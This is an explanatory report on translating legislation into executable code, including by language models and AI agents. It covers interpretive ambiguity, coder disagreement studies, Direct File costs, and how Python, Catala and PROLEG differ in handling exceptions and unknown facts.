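# Faithfulness when AI agents translate regulation into running code

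## From legal text to executable rules: the background

Governments and companies apply much of the law by computer. Software calculates taxes, checks whether families qualify for food assistance, and flags transactions that banks have to report. Somebody first has to restate each legal rule in a form that a computer can execute. Both the restatement and the act of writing it are called encoding. Research on encoding goes back to the 1950s, and it has become more urgent since AI systems began to write encodings directly from legal text.

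A short invented provision shows what the work involves:

> A household receives a heating allowance of €300 for the year if its income in the previous year was below €20,000 and at least one member is 65 or older.

In Python, a common programming language, an encoding might look like this:

```python
def heating_allowance(income_last_year, ages):
    if income_last_year < 20000 and max(ages) >= 65:
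        return 300
    return 0
```

The function takes two facts about a household, last year's income and the members' ages, and returns an amount of money. If a programmer typed `<=` instead of `<`, the program would still run, but it would pay €300 to a household with an income of exactly €20,000, which the provision does not cover. No error message would appear, because the computer runs the code without access to the provision.

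Other problems lie outside the code. The provision doesn't specify whether "income" means income before or after tax, or on which day the oldest member must have turned 65. The function accepts whatever numbers it receives, so whoever supplies them decides both points, perhaps without noticing. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* (2020) makes the general point that making a rule actionable by a machine also requires coding an interpretation of it. In this report, faithfulness is the degree to which an encoding gives the results that the law, properly interpreted, requires.

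### From logical drafting to language models

The first proposals concerned how to draft legal text and did not require a computer. Allen (1957), in *Symbolic Logic*, traced much litigation over statutes and contracts to unintended ambiguity and offered a layout to prevent it. The drafter breaks a sentence into its elementary propositions, writes the conditions above a horizontal line and the consequences below it, and marks each "and", "or" and "not" explicitly. A single line means "if", and a double line means "if and only if".

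Legislatures often leave that last difference unclear. When a statute says that consequence Q follows if fact P holds, some courts accept that other facts could also lead to Q, while others assume that by naming P the legislature excluded everything else. The heating provision has the same gap, because it grants the allowance to one group of households and doesn't mention the rest. Yet the last line of the code, `return 0`, gives every other household nothing. Allen also showed that this ambiguity grows quickly. A sentence with two joint conditions and two joint consequences can stand for any one of at least twenty different pairs of simple "if" statements. Drafters sometimes want ambiguity, and his scheme kept the ordinary words "if P then Q" for that purpose. The Python function has no equivalent, because it must return some amount for every household.

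*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early encoding of a real statute. The group, at Imperial College London, translated most of the 1981 act into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. Section 1(1) of the act makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect a British citizen if the father or mother is a British citizen or settled in the country at the time of birth. The first version of the rule followed the text closely: x is a British citizen if x was born in the UK on a date y, y is on or after commencement, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y.

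The group had to revise that version because subsection (3) deals with people who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". Each rule therefore had to record which subsection conferred citizenship, and from what date. Section 47 required more changes, because it allows a child to become legitimate when the parents later marry. Under the act a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, so fatherhood could now begin at the marriage instead of at the child's birth, and the group had to revise every rule that mentioned a parent. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a small change forced a restructuring was "largely a matter of luck".

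The group also had to add things that the act left out. It assumed that an abandoned baby becomes a citizen on the day somebody finds it, although the act treats such a child as if it met the conditions that apply at birth. Phrases like "good character" have open texture, meaning that their application to new cases is not settled in advance. For these, the program assumed that the condition held and gave a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

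Fariba Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. Sergot and colleagues estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules. They never meant to build a working service and tried the program on only a limited number of cases, so the two months show how long it took to write a draft.

The phrase "rules as code" is much younger. It comes from Better Rules, a 2018 New Zealand government project in which a team of legislative drafters, policy specialists, business analysts and software developers spent three weeks trying to code two statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), defined the idea as an official version of rules "in a machine-consumable form", existing alongside the text. Machine-consumable is a stronger condition than machine-readable,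 because a computer can process a statute file with every section tagged and still be unable to calculate a rebate from it.

Mohun and Roberts distinguished two senses of "rules as code". It can mean an output, which is any coded version of a rule, or a way of making rules in which officials write the code during drafting. They were more interested in the second. They knew of no government that had adopted the approach on a large scale, and they said that the legal status of coded rules and the procedure for correcting errors in them were both unresolved. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, found no settled consensus on what the term covers and attributed this partly to the mix of professions involved. This report uses the term in a narrower sense, to mean a movement to publish or maintain official rules in machine-executable form alongside the text.

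Language models made it possible for a program to write executable rules. These models are trained on large amounts of text and produce new text, including computer code, by predicting what is likely to come next. The first trials on legal rules gave mixed results. In *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, Soni and Kennedy describe a 2023 experiment in which people compared rules that a model and human authors had extracted from the same legislation, without knowing which was which. For simple provisions, 78% preferred the model's version, but only 37.5% did for hard ones, where the model left out important elements or added assumptions with no basis in the text.

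In 2024, a Georgetown University team tested GPT-4o and two chatbots on the food assistance and Medicaid rules of seven US states. The team concluded in the Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* that models could help produce code from policy but needed outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the logic was complex.

Those trials are now old. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn US tax forms and their instructions into a program of more than 10,000 lines. Such systems are usually AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps using tools such as search, code execution and tests. An agent can write the heating function, run it on sample households and revise it when an amount comes out wrong.

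Many projects add a solver, an older and different kind of program that determines whether any case satisfies a set of logical conditions. If a solver were used to find a household for which the `<` and `<=` versions of the heating rule give different results, it would return one with an income of exactly €20,000 and a member aged 65 or over. If two versions gave the same result for every household, it would prove that no such household exists.

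### Three kinds of project, and the people who do the encoding

Most encoding starts from a law already in force, as the British Nationality Act program did and tax software does. The text has authority, so the code has to follow it even where the wording is clumsy. By the time a programmer finds a gap, the legislature has usually stopped working on the law, so the programmer fills the gap.

Drafting text and code together is meant to avoid this. A coder who is unsure whether "income" means before or after tax can ask the drafter, who can still change the sentence. In January 1984, Sergot and colleagues showed their program to Home Office officials who had worked on the act, and the officials said an executable version could have helped with drafting and redrafting. Mohun and Roberts considered joint drafting the more complete form of rules as code and the less tested, since early projects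 had mostly encoded existing rules.

In compliance by design, by contrast, an organisation builds legal requirements into a system so that the system checks or enforces them as it runs. A benefits calculator shows a household what it may receive, whereas a payment system with a built-in legal limit blocks any transfer that exceeds it. The encoding may be identical, but a mistake in the payment system's rules takes effect at once. Diver arranges projects by their potential impact on law, from tags that make statutes easier to search, through coded rules that companies install in their own systems, to rules that a legislature would enact as code and enforce automatically. He adds that few people working on rules as code are aiming for the last of these.

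The people who write a law seldom encode it. In US benefits programmes, according to the Digital Government Hub, an agency's policy team, its technology team or an outside vendor does the work, and one state official described updating the code in old systems as "a scramble". When the Georgetown team wrote, no US government agency published its eligibility code as open source. To build their own screening tools and benefits calculators, civil-society groups have had to read the same manuals and code the same rules again. Regulated firms also encode the rules that apply to them, or buy software that does. Mohun and Roberts cite an estimate that the global market for regulatory technology was worth $2.87 billion in 2018.

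One regulation may therefore exist in dozens of encodings that nobody has compared. An official version would avoid much of the repeated work, but any misreading in it would spread to every system that relied on it.

### What manual encoding costs

Encoding law by hand is expensive partly because there is so much of it. OpenTaxSolver, a free, hand-written tax program, covers only a selection of US forms. Han and colleagues counted 14,114 lines in its solver code for 2024 and 16,060 for 2025, and three newly added forms account for about three quarters of the growth. Soni and Kennedy consider modern law too large and complex to encode by hand without significant resources. The work also requires people who can read both statutes and programs, and they have to start again with every amendment.

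The usual example of the cost is Direct File, a free service through which Americans could prepare a federal tax return and submit it directly to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, the IRS reported spending $16.2 million on the service in fiscal year 2025 alone, as of that May, with $12.7 million going to technology and $3.5 million to customer service. Direct File was already in its second season by then. Han and colleagues cite TIGTA when they write that the service took $16 million and more than two years to build, but they misread the dollar figure as the cost of building it.

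TIGTA's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2025), an audit of the 2024 pilot, reports the earlier costs. The Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) gives further figures from IRS reports.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| TIGTA, 2025 audit | Developing and operating the pilot, to 20 April 2024 | $24.6 million |
| TIGTA, 2025 audit | Estimate of staff and login costs missing from that figure | $8.8 million |
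| TIGTA, 2026 audit | Fiscal year 2025, as of May 2025 | $16.2 million |
| Department of the Treasury | The pilot, to 20 April 2024, with seconded staff | at least $31.8 million |
| Department of the Treasury | The 2025 filing season, to 15 April 2025 | at least $41 million |

The three audit figures add up to about $50 million but leave out spending between late April and September 2024. Treasury's two figures add up to about $73 million. Both totals omit the work of IRS support functions such as legal counsel. By either total, $16 million is a fraction of the system's cost.

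Both totals cover more than the cost of encoding tax law. The pilot figures include $11.6 million for a feasibility study and report to Congress, and the rest paid for help staff, design and operations as well as code. None of these documents lists the cost of translating the rules separately, so the Direct File totals show what a working public service costs and set only a loose upper limit on the cost of encoding.

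The duration is just as hard to pin down. Treasury dates the earliest work to 2021. Congress funded the study in August 2022, and the pilot opened in February 2024. Managers received an order to halt development in mid-March 2025, and Treasury announced the suspension of the service that October. "More than two years" is fair if counted from 2021. The service handled only simple returns. It accepted wages, benefits, interest and some retirement income, and allowed only the standard deduction and a limited set of credits. People with self-employment or rental income had to file some other way.

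Direct File and the IRS's main filing system did not apply the same checks, though both belonged to the IRS. The main system tests each electronic return against a list of "business rules" and rejects those that fail. TIGTA found 41 of these rules that Direct File could have used to warn people before they submitted. Without the warnings, 2,037 taxpayers filed 3,144 returns that the IRS then rejected. By 20 April 2025 the Direct File team had fixed seven of the 41.

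Sadri's two months and Direct File's tens of millions of dollars measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that drafting the rules costs less than testing them, keeping them current and supporting the people who depend on them. Language models make drafting cheaper. Han and colleagues note that a well-formed program may still encode a different rule from the one in the legal text, so faster drafting leaves more code to check.

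Translating law into code raises two questions. The first is how to check whether the code matches the law, when the law is written in prose and nobody has written down the right answer for most of the cases the code will handle. The second is who is responsible for the interpretation the code applies. For example, a household may lose its heating allowance because a programmer or a model interpreted "income" as income before tax. No legislature voted for that interpretation, and the household may never learn that somebody chose it.

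## Where legal text leaves the coder a choice

Anyone who encodes the heating provision has to decide what "income" means, because the text leaves it open. Deciding between readings of the text is an interpretive choice, and an encoder can make one without noticing. A reviewer needs a standard to check whether the choice was right. That standard could be the provision's wording, the legislature's purpose, the practice of the agency that applies the provision, or the courts' interpretation.

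### When the standards disagree

In most cases all four lead to the same result, but in this invented case they don't. A retired couple lives on a pension of €19,000 a year. Last year the pension fund also paid them €3,000 it owed them from an earlier year. They apply for the heating allowance, which requires an income below €20,000 in the previous year.

Read literally, the rule excludes the couple, because they received €22,000 that year. If the legislature wanted to help poor pensioners heat their homes, the couple should qualify, since they are no richer than neighbours whose pension fund paid on time. If the agency's manual tells staff to ignore back payments only when the applicant sends in a separate form, the couple qualifies if they know to send it. If a court has ruled, in a dispute over a similar benefit, that back pay belongs to the year in which it fell due, they qualify under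 that reading without any form. The programmer has to put one of these results into the code.

Courts sometimes interpret legal terms differently than a programmer might expect. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swiss Federal Supreme Court decision about a driver who unbuckled the seat belt at a red light and buckled it again. The court held that this happened "while driving". Code that tested whether the car's speed was above zero would give the opposite answer.

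Agency practice is the weakest standard, since an agency can apply the law wrongly for years. Australia's "robodebt" system raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous welfare debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. An encoding that matched the agency's practice exactly would have included the same error.

The courts' reading has the best claim to be the one encoded, partly because it already accounts for both the words and the purpose of the provision. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in Australia. The High Court held in 1998 that a provision's legal meaning ordinarily matches its grammatical meaning, but that context, consequences or purpose may require another reading.

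Courts have often not interpreted the provision that a coder has to translate. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that in some jurisdictions only judges can interpret a provision authentically, and they do so only for provisions that parties have disputed before them. Australian judges can't advise a coder in advance, because the constitution confines them to live disputes. For many provisions, the coder therefore has to predict what a court would decide, and nobody can certify that the prediction is correct.

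People also differ in which standard they use. Burdon and co-authors (2024) identified separate computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpretation in the coding of legislation and regulatory guidance.

### Where the choices come from

Some choices come from grammar. Van Leeuwen, Zbiegień and Steging discuss an example in *When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language* (2025). They took it from a webinar held by Poland's Government Legislation Centre. It is an artificial article, based on one in the Polish Criminal Code, that punishes drivers who are under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and pose a threat. The sentence has two readings:

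```python
(alcohol or drugs) and threat    # every case needs a threat
alcohol or (drugs and threat)    # only drug cases need one
```

A drunk driver who poses no threat to anyone is punishable only under the lower reading. A programmer who copied the conditions into Python in order, without brackets, would get that reading, because Python groups "and" before "or". When van Leeuwen's group asked ChatGPT to encode the article, it produced the upper reading in all ten runs, and further prompting never produced the lower one. Neither method reveals the ambiguity. Longer provisions can have many more readings. Allen, who devised the 1957 drafting scheme, and his colleague Saxon derived 48 interpretations of varying strength from a two-sentence provision.

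Exceptions cause similar trouble because a phrase beginning with "unless" may qualify one item in a list or all of them. Cross-references can also be unclear. For example, the Australian Copyright Act gives the owner of a work certain rights over adaptations of "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to search back through the section to find which work that is.

A single vague term can also leave the coder a choice, because it has borderline cases. A new tyre is not bald, and no tyre becomes bald by losing one molecule of rubber, yet some tyres are bald. A magistrate can apply a law against driving on bald tyres well enough without an exact cutoff, but a program needs a specific tread depth, so the coder has to choose a threshold that the legislature didn't set.

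Open texture is a related but deeper problem. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for words whose definitions can't settle every unforeseen case, even if their meaning is clear today. H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal theory. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but its wording alone doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or a toy car.

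Even counting can become uncertain in this way. As Guitton and colleagues recount, a Texas woman who was 34 weeks pregnant drove in a highway lane reserved for cars with at least two people. She contested her ticket on the ground that, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, her unborn child should count as the second. A coder who had written `people >= 2` a year earlier would have seen no interpretive choice there at all. (Guitton's group uses "open texture" more broadly than Waismann did, to include ambiguity and ordinary vagueness.)

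Gaps are questions that the legislature never addressed, often because human enforcement didn't raise them. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, explains why speed limits look ideal to automate. Speeding is a strict liability offence, so a driver's reasons don't matter, and a program seems to need only two numbers. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* describes how Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti tested this by giving 52 programmers the same speed data from one car and asking each to automate enforcement (covered in Robohub's *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

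The programmers had to decide whether each sensor reading above the speed limit was a separate offence or whether an unbroken run of readings counted as one. Officers enforcing the limit by hand can't track speed that finely, according to a passage of the paper quoted on Slashdot. The programs issued different numbers of tickets for the same drive. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the experimenters told groups which standard to follow, one of them being "the letter of the law", so part of this difference was built in. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the assigned standard as well as how much programmers disagree on their own.

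Provisions can also conflict, and sometimes a single sentence contains conflicting terms. Australia's National Health Act provided that an authority deciding on pharmacies "must comply" with the minister's "guidelines". "Must" suggests a binding rule, while "guidelines" usually means advice, and the question reached the Federal Court in *Smoker v Pharmacy Restructuring Authority*. Lawyers can resolve some conflicts by preferring the later provision, the superior law or the reading that best serves the statute's purpose. These methods don't always work, and a program that encodes both sides of a conflict has no consistent answer.

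Legislatures leave some questions open on purpose. They write "reasonable" so that a judge can weigh the facts, or they settle on a vague phrase because the parties couldn't agree on a precise one. The Copyright Act lists matters that a court must consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, but it introduces the list with "include", so the court may consider others. A coder who treats that list as a complete test removes discretion that the legislature gave the court.

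Even where the text is clear, two more choices depend on the encoder's plans. Van Leeuwen's group worked with a legal expert on articles of the Japanese Civil Code, drawing each as a tree with a verdict at the top and the facts that determine it below. For Article 593, on free loans of property, the verdict they chose was whether the loan takes effect. They then couldn't use the tree to answer two bar exam questions about the same article, one on whether such a loan must be in writing and the other on whether a borrower can claim damages after the owner transfers the building to someone else.

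The group concluded that no single encoding of an article fits every question about it, and that answering a question often requires other articles too. The encoder also chooses the level of detail. A tree with more branches records more of the law but is harder to read, and each added branch may introduce a condition that isn't in the text. The group had little trouble with several articles, including one on whether a person who steps in to rescue someone else's property must pay for any damage. They describe their study as one of hard cases and don't claim that most law is as difficult.

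### What legal translators learned about literal versions

Translators of statutes faced this problem long before programmers did. Switzerland publishes its federal laws in German, French and Italian, with equal authority in each language. Legal translators traditionally worked as close to word for word as they could. In 1907 the translator Rossel put the Swiss Civil Code into natural French instead of following the German syntax, and critics attacked the result. Practice has since moved in Rossel's direction. Canada treats its legal translators as co-drafters, who may reword or delete text as long as they stay faithful to the source.

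In 2024, legal scholars applied three standards from this field to code. Fidelity to the text means keeping to the statute's wording and structure and consulting nothing else. Fidelity to the legal instrument means reading the provision roughly as a court would, with its context, purpose and any binding precedent. Fidelity to function means serving the purpose set out in a client's brief, and the coder may use whatever helps, including regulators' guides and industry reports.

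The three standards lead to different code for a word like "reasonable". The literal coder asks the user a yes-or-no question. A coder following the legal instrument may ask the same question but flags the answer as a legal judgment, so that nobody mistakes it for a plain fact such as a date of birth. A coder working for a cautious company may replace the word with a list of factors from past court cases and count doubtful cases as breaches.

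The scholars mainly criticized literal coding, which they regard as the field's default. They count the British Nationality Act program as an early instance, although Sergot's group did consider the intended meaning where a literal reading was clearly wrong. One objection is that literal coders assume each prescriptive clause has a single correct meaning, and the examples above show how often that assumption fails. Another is that an encoding which leaves every ambiguity for its users to resolve helps people without legal training little more than the statute itself does.

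The most serious objection to literalism is that coders have to resolve some ambiguities. Anyone coding the drink-driving article must choose where to put the brackets. A coder can make that choice without noticing the ambiguity, and literalism offers no method for noticing it.

The alternatives also have weaknesses. The scholars argue that in the pharmacy case a coder working to a client's brief would probably have found the right reading, because that coder could consult an agreement between the minister and the Pharmacy Guild that lay behind the law. But the court itself traced the inconsistency to that agreement, so a coder imitating the court's method might well have consulted it too.

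The scholars also accept that code written for fidelity to function generally can't pass as a faithful representation of the law. A bank that treats doubtful transactions as reportable mostly burdens itself, but a benefits agency that is equally cautious deprives people of money the law grants them. Nobody has yet tested whether any of the three standards leads coders to produce better encodings than the others.

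### Three coders and one Copyright Act

The closest study of how trained people encode law differently is a two-week experiment that Witt and colleagues ran in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on an encoding project. In the first week, each assistant encoded four sections of the Australian Copyright Act that allow "fair dealing" with a protected work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They worked in separate files, could not talk to one another, and had up to 7.5 hours. The experimenters told them to assume that copyright existed in the work and to ignore case law.

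The second week covered three other sections, on what copyright consists of, which works it protects and what infringes it. This time the participants first spent two hours together agreeing on a list of atoms, the coding language's name for basic statements that can be true or false, such as "is a person". Then each wrote rules alone, as before.

To measure similarity, the researchers divided the number of atoms that two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They did the same for rules. They compared the files both as submitted and after standardising names and tenses, removing words like "the", and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

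| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no shared terms | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Some rise in shared atoms was to be expected, because the participants had just written a common list of terms. The rules are more informative, because each person still had to write those alone. Well under half of them matched, even in the cleaned files from the second week. With three participants and different sections each week, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the meeting, and Witt's group warns against generalising from it.

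Coders can also get a low score without disagreeing about the law. One coder treated "research or study" as a single atom, and another split it into several. For a provision that excludes computer programs, one coder wrote a single rule with a "not" in it, and another wrote three rules, two of them for the exception. Both versions were valid. The program compared wording and structure but never ran the encodings on cases to see whether their results differed. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) found that, across nine language-model encodings of ten EU provisions, structural similarity did not predict whether the encodings decided cases alike, though some of the splits between them did match real controversies among legal commentators.

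Some of the differences were legal. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in judging whether a use for research is fair. "Shall" creates a duty to consider them, but one of the three participants encoded them as plain facts with no duty attached. Witt's group also worried about the merged atom for "research or study", since an Australian court had examined the two words separately. The merged atom is less clearly a problem, because the exception covers both activities and the result is right as long as whoever answers the question considers each of them.

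Because of such differences, Witt's group distinguishes technical validation, which checks whether an encoding follows the coding language's rules and the project's conventions, from legal alignment, which checks whether it matches the meaning courts would give the statute. For alignment, the coder reads the provision, then the surrounding Act, then looks for Parliament's purpose, and applies the standard presumptions of interpretation if doubt remains. The coder then returns to the text before writing the code and testing it on cases.

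An encoding can pass validation but still fail alignment. Validation can even cause the failure, when someone rearranges a rule to suit the programming language and changes its meaning. The percentages in the table are all technical measures. The group did only preliminary testing against case law, so there is no comparable figure for how closely the encodings matched the law.

### Lawyers and programmers on the same team

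Witt's group recommends that encoding teams combine legal and programming skills. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested a version of that advice in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave 15 teams part of the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a web tool that would advise debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

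The excerpt listed three kinds of debt that bankruptcy doesn't cancel: debts from certain kinds of fraud and theft, family support, and student loans (with an exception for "undue hardship"). Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan should get advice on both. When the researchers ran invented debtors through all 15 tools, only two tools, one from each type of team, handled the three kinds of debt correctly.

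Most of the failures were plain misreadings. Some computer scientists concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy, and several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in college. In the mixed teams, the law students explained the law correctly in direct discussion, but the outlines and flowcharts they handed over were incomplete. One flowchart ended when a user reported a fraud debt, before reaching the question about student loans. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the tool.

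The coder had to choose how to read "undue hardship", a term US courts interpret differently depending on where the debtor lives. Most federal circuits apply the *Brunner* test, which requires debtors to show that repayment would keep them from a minimal standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The First and Eighth Circuits weigh all the circumstances and are more lenient.

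None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six had their tools put the phrase to the user nearly verbatim, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy. All six mixed teams recognised the ambiguity. Five handled it by making the courts' tests more rigid, because they thought code needed sharp boundaries. Many of the law students replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, and one tool asked whether the debtor would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities. Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors small comforts such as keeping a pet. The sixth team's law student refused to encode the phrase, and that team's tool referred student debtors to a lawyer.

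Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists, but none of the six law students, were willing to let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case. The participants were all students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues compare the conditions to a legal hackathon and warn against applying the results to large commercial developers. Six mixed teams are also too few to show that lawyers make no difference to accuracy. The law students clearly helped their teams notice the ambiguous phrase, since every team with a law student did. Noticing it mostly led to a version of the law that was harsher on debtors.

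People agree more readily about where the difficult words are. Guitton and colleagues asked 26 participants to mark open-textured terms in legislation and compared their markings in pairs. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.7, which is high for this kind of task (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Four annotators gave similar results to a group with twenty more when flagging which clauses contained open texture. A project could therefore have a few people mark up a statute before anyone writes code. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues (2025) propose giving the same job to language models.

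### Should some provisions stay out of code?

A common recommendation is to encode only clear rules and leave the rest to people. Mohun and Roberts encouraged governments to start with prescriptive rules that leave little discretion, and Witt's group also found self-contained, prescriptive provisions more suitable than vague ones. This advice makes sense because a program that gives a fixed answer changes any law that requires a judge to weigh the circumstances of each case.

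The distinction between clear rules and those that need judgment works badly, though, for sorting whole provisions. Speed limits and the separate treatment of debts are about as clear as law gets, yet programmers diverged on speed limits and mostly got the treatment of debts wrong. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes criticize the distinction, arguing that every rule in natural language needs some interpretation. Many provisions that depend on judgment also contain parts that a computer can handle. The student loan exception depends on undue hardship, but a program can still establish that the debt is a student loan, that the exception applies to no other debt on the list, and which circuit's test governs the case.

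This suggests deciding term by term and marking in the code where a person has to judge. Sergot's program did something similar when it answered that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character. The participants in the copyright experiment put an asterisk in the description of each uncertain term and noted that somebody should consult the case law. Witt's group also suggests cautious names, such as `potentialCopyrightInfringement` instead of `copyrightInfringement`, so that the output doesn't look like a ruling.

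A marker helps only if the right person answers it. The six bankruptcy tools that asked users about undue hardship left the judgment to debtors, who had no way of knowing what courts mean by the phrase, and few of the tools offered any guidance. If a debtor answers "no" out of modesty or confusion, the program still gives a definite and possibly wrong result. The question should reach someone with the authority and knowledge to answer it, and the program should record the answer separately from ordinary facts.

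Markers also take time, and coders can place them only where they have noticed a choice. A coder who sees only one reading of the drink-driving article won't mark it. A company that has to comply with a new law may be unable to wait for a judgment anyway, and may have to build on its best guess and change the system if a court later disagrees. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues, using the EU's AI Act as their example, describe organisations that must interpret a law before they can design a way to comply with it.

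Some provisions depend almost entirely on judgment. Code for a duty to act in good faith would only take a person's answer to whether someone acted in good faith and return it unchanged, so there is little reason to write it. For most other provisions, a partial encoding is defensible as long as users can see which results the program calculated and which depend on someone's opinion.

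## How the formal language preserves or changes legal meaning

The choice of programming language settles part of a law's interpretation before anyone writes a rule. Dates are a simple example. Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, or up to $500,000 for a surviving spouse who sells "not later than 2 years after the date of death". If the death occurred on 29 February 2004, it is unclear when the two years end, because 2006 had no 29 February.

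*Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) reports that, for the same calculation, Java's date library gives 28 February 2006 and the `date` tool in Coreutils, a common set of command-line programs, gives 1 March. A spouse who sold on 1 March would get the larger exemption under one program but not the other, although neither programmer had decided anything about tax law. Python's `datetime` module doesn't support adding months. Catala, a language designed for tax and benefit rules, stops with an error until the coder chooses whether to round up or down.

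No single date-rounding rule would suit every statute. Article 641 of the French code of civil procedure rounds deadlines down, while other branches of law don't specify a direction or round up. In a Catala encoding of French housing benefits, Monat's group found age tests whose results depended on rounding for people born on 29 February. They rounded up and tried to contact the agencies for clarification. They thought it would be better to calculate both ways and give the applicant the more favourable result.

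### One rule in three languages

Suppose the legislature adds an exception to the heating allowance, which pays €300 to households with an income below €20,000 and a member aged 65 or older:

> A household does not receive the allowance if its rent includes heating.

A 70-year-old tenant with an income of €15,000 applies. She has lost her lease and the landlord doesn't reply, so nobody knows whether her rent includes heating. A Python encoding might contain these lines:

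```python
if income < 20000 and oldest >= 65 and not heating_in_rent:
    return 300
return 0
```

Python uses the value `None` for missing information, and `not None` is true, so the tenant receives €300. Another programmer might have recorded the same fact the other way round, as `pays_own_heating`, and tested for that. `None` counts as false, so the tenant would then receive nothing. The two programs give the same result for every household whose facts are complete.

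In Catala, slightly simplified, the coder writes the general rule and then the exception:

```
definition allowance
  under condition income < €20,000 and oldest >= 65
  consequence equals €300

exception definition allowance
  under condition heating_in_rent
  consequence equals €0
```

If the coder has declared `heating_in_rent` as an input, the program stops with an error when it reaches the missing value, and an official must handle the case.

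PROLEG, which the Japanese computer scientist Ken Satoh developed to model how judges reason, also separates rules from exceptions:

```
allowance(H) <= low_income(H), member_65_or_older(H).
exception(allowance(H), heating_in_rent(H)).
```

Here, separating the conditions from the exception also divides the burden of proof. The tenant must prove the conditions, and the agency must prove the exception. The agency hasn't proved the exception, so the tenant receives €300.

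| Encoding | Result when nobody knows whether the rent includes heating |
|---|---|
| Python, testing `not heating_in_rent` | €300 |
| Python, testing `pays_own_heating` | €0 |
| Catala, with the fact as a required input | Error, no result |
| PROLEG, heating in the rent as an exception | €300, because the agency didn't prove the exception |
| PROLEG, paying for heating as a condition | €0, because the tenant didn't prove the condition |

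Python and PROLEG can produce the same two amounts, but a lawyer can check the PROLEG version against the law on burdens of proof. In Python, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to name a variable. The provision doesn't settle who bears the burden. The added sentence reads like an exception for the agency to prove, but an agency might reasonably ask every applicant for a lease.

### What happens to unproved facts

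PROLEG builds on Prolog, the language of the British Nationality Act program, and keeps its convention of negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't prove it. This works well for most exceptions, since an official doesn't need proof that no exception applies before paying a benefit.

Treating an unproved fact as false works badly for a claimant with missing papers. If a tenant has lost her birth certificate, `member_65_or_older` fails, and the program treats her like a 40-year-old. A letter based on that result might tell her she is too young, when the file shows only that nobody has proved her age. An official who knew that her age was unproved could ask for a passport or a pension record. To preserve the difference between "too young" and "age unproved", the coder has to record "unknown" as a separate answer.

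The Imperial College group met a harder version of this problem in the British Nationality Act. The act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the program concludes that a baby has no qualifying parent whenever it can't prove otherwise, it denies citizenship to the children the provision protects, because nobody knows who their parents are. The group got around the problem by asking the user directly for some of the negative facts, such as whether a parent was not a citizen.

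In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*, Robert Kowalski pointed out that a coder who writes "P if Q" in Prolog also gets "P only if Q", whether or not the legislature intended it. Prolog automatically resolves the ambiguity between "if" and "if and only if" that Allen had described in 1957. Kowalski proposed that the coder explicitly declare which definitions are complete, and that only for those definitions should the program treat failure to prove a statement as showing it is false. Section 37(4) of the British Nationality Act makes such a declaration by ruling out any way of acquiring Commonwealth citizenship other than under the act.

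A program that records unknown facts also needs a rule for which party loses when a fact stays unknown. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) uses a medical malpractice case in which the patient must prove liability but the doctor must prove the absence of negligence. If the doctor's evidence isn't convincing, the court takes negligence as established. The required strength of proof can also differ. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017), a lack of justification leads to liability in both a civil and a criminal case, but each case sets a different burden. A single true-or-false variable called `justified` wouldn't record that difference.

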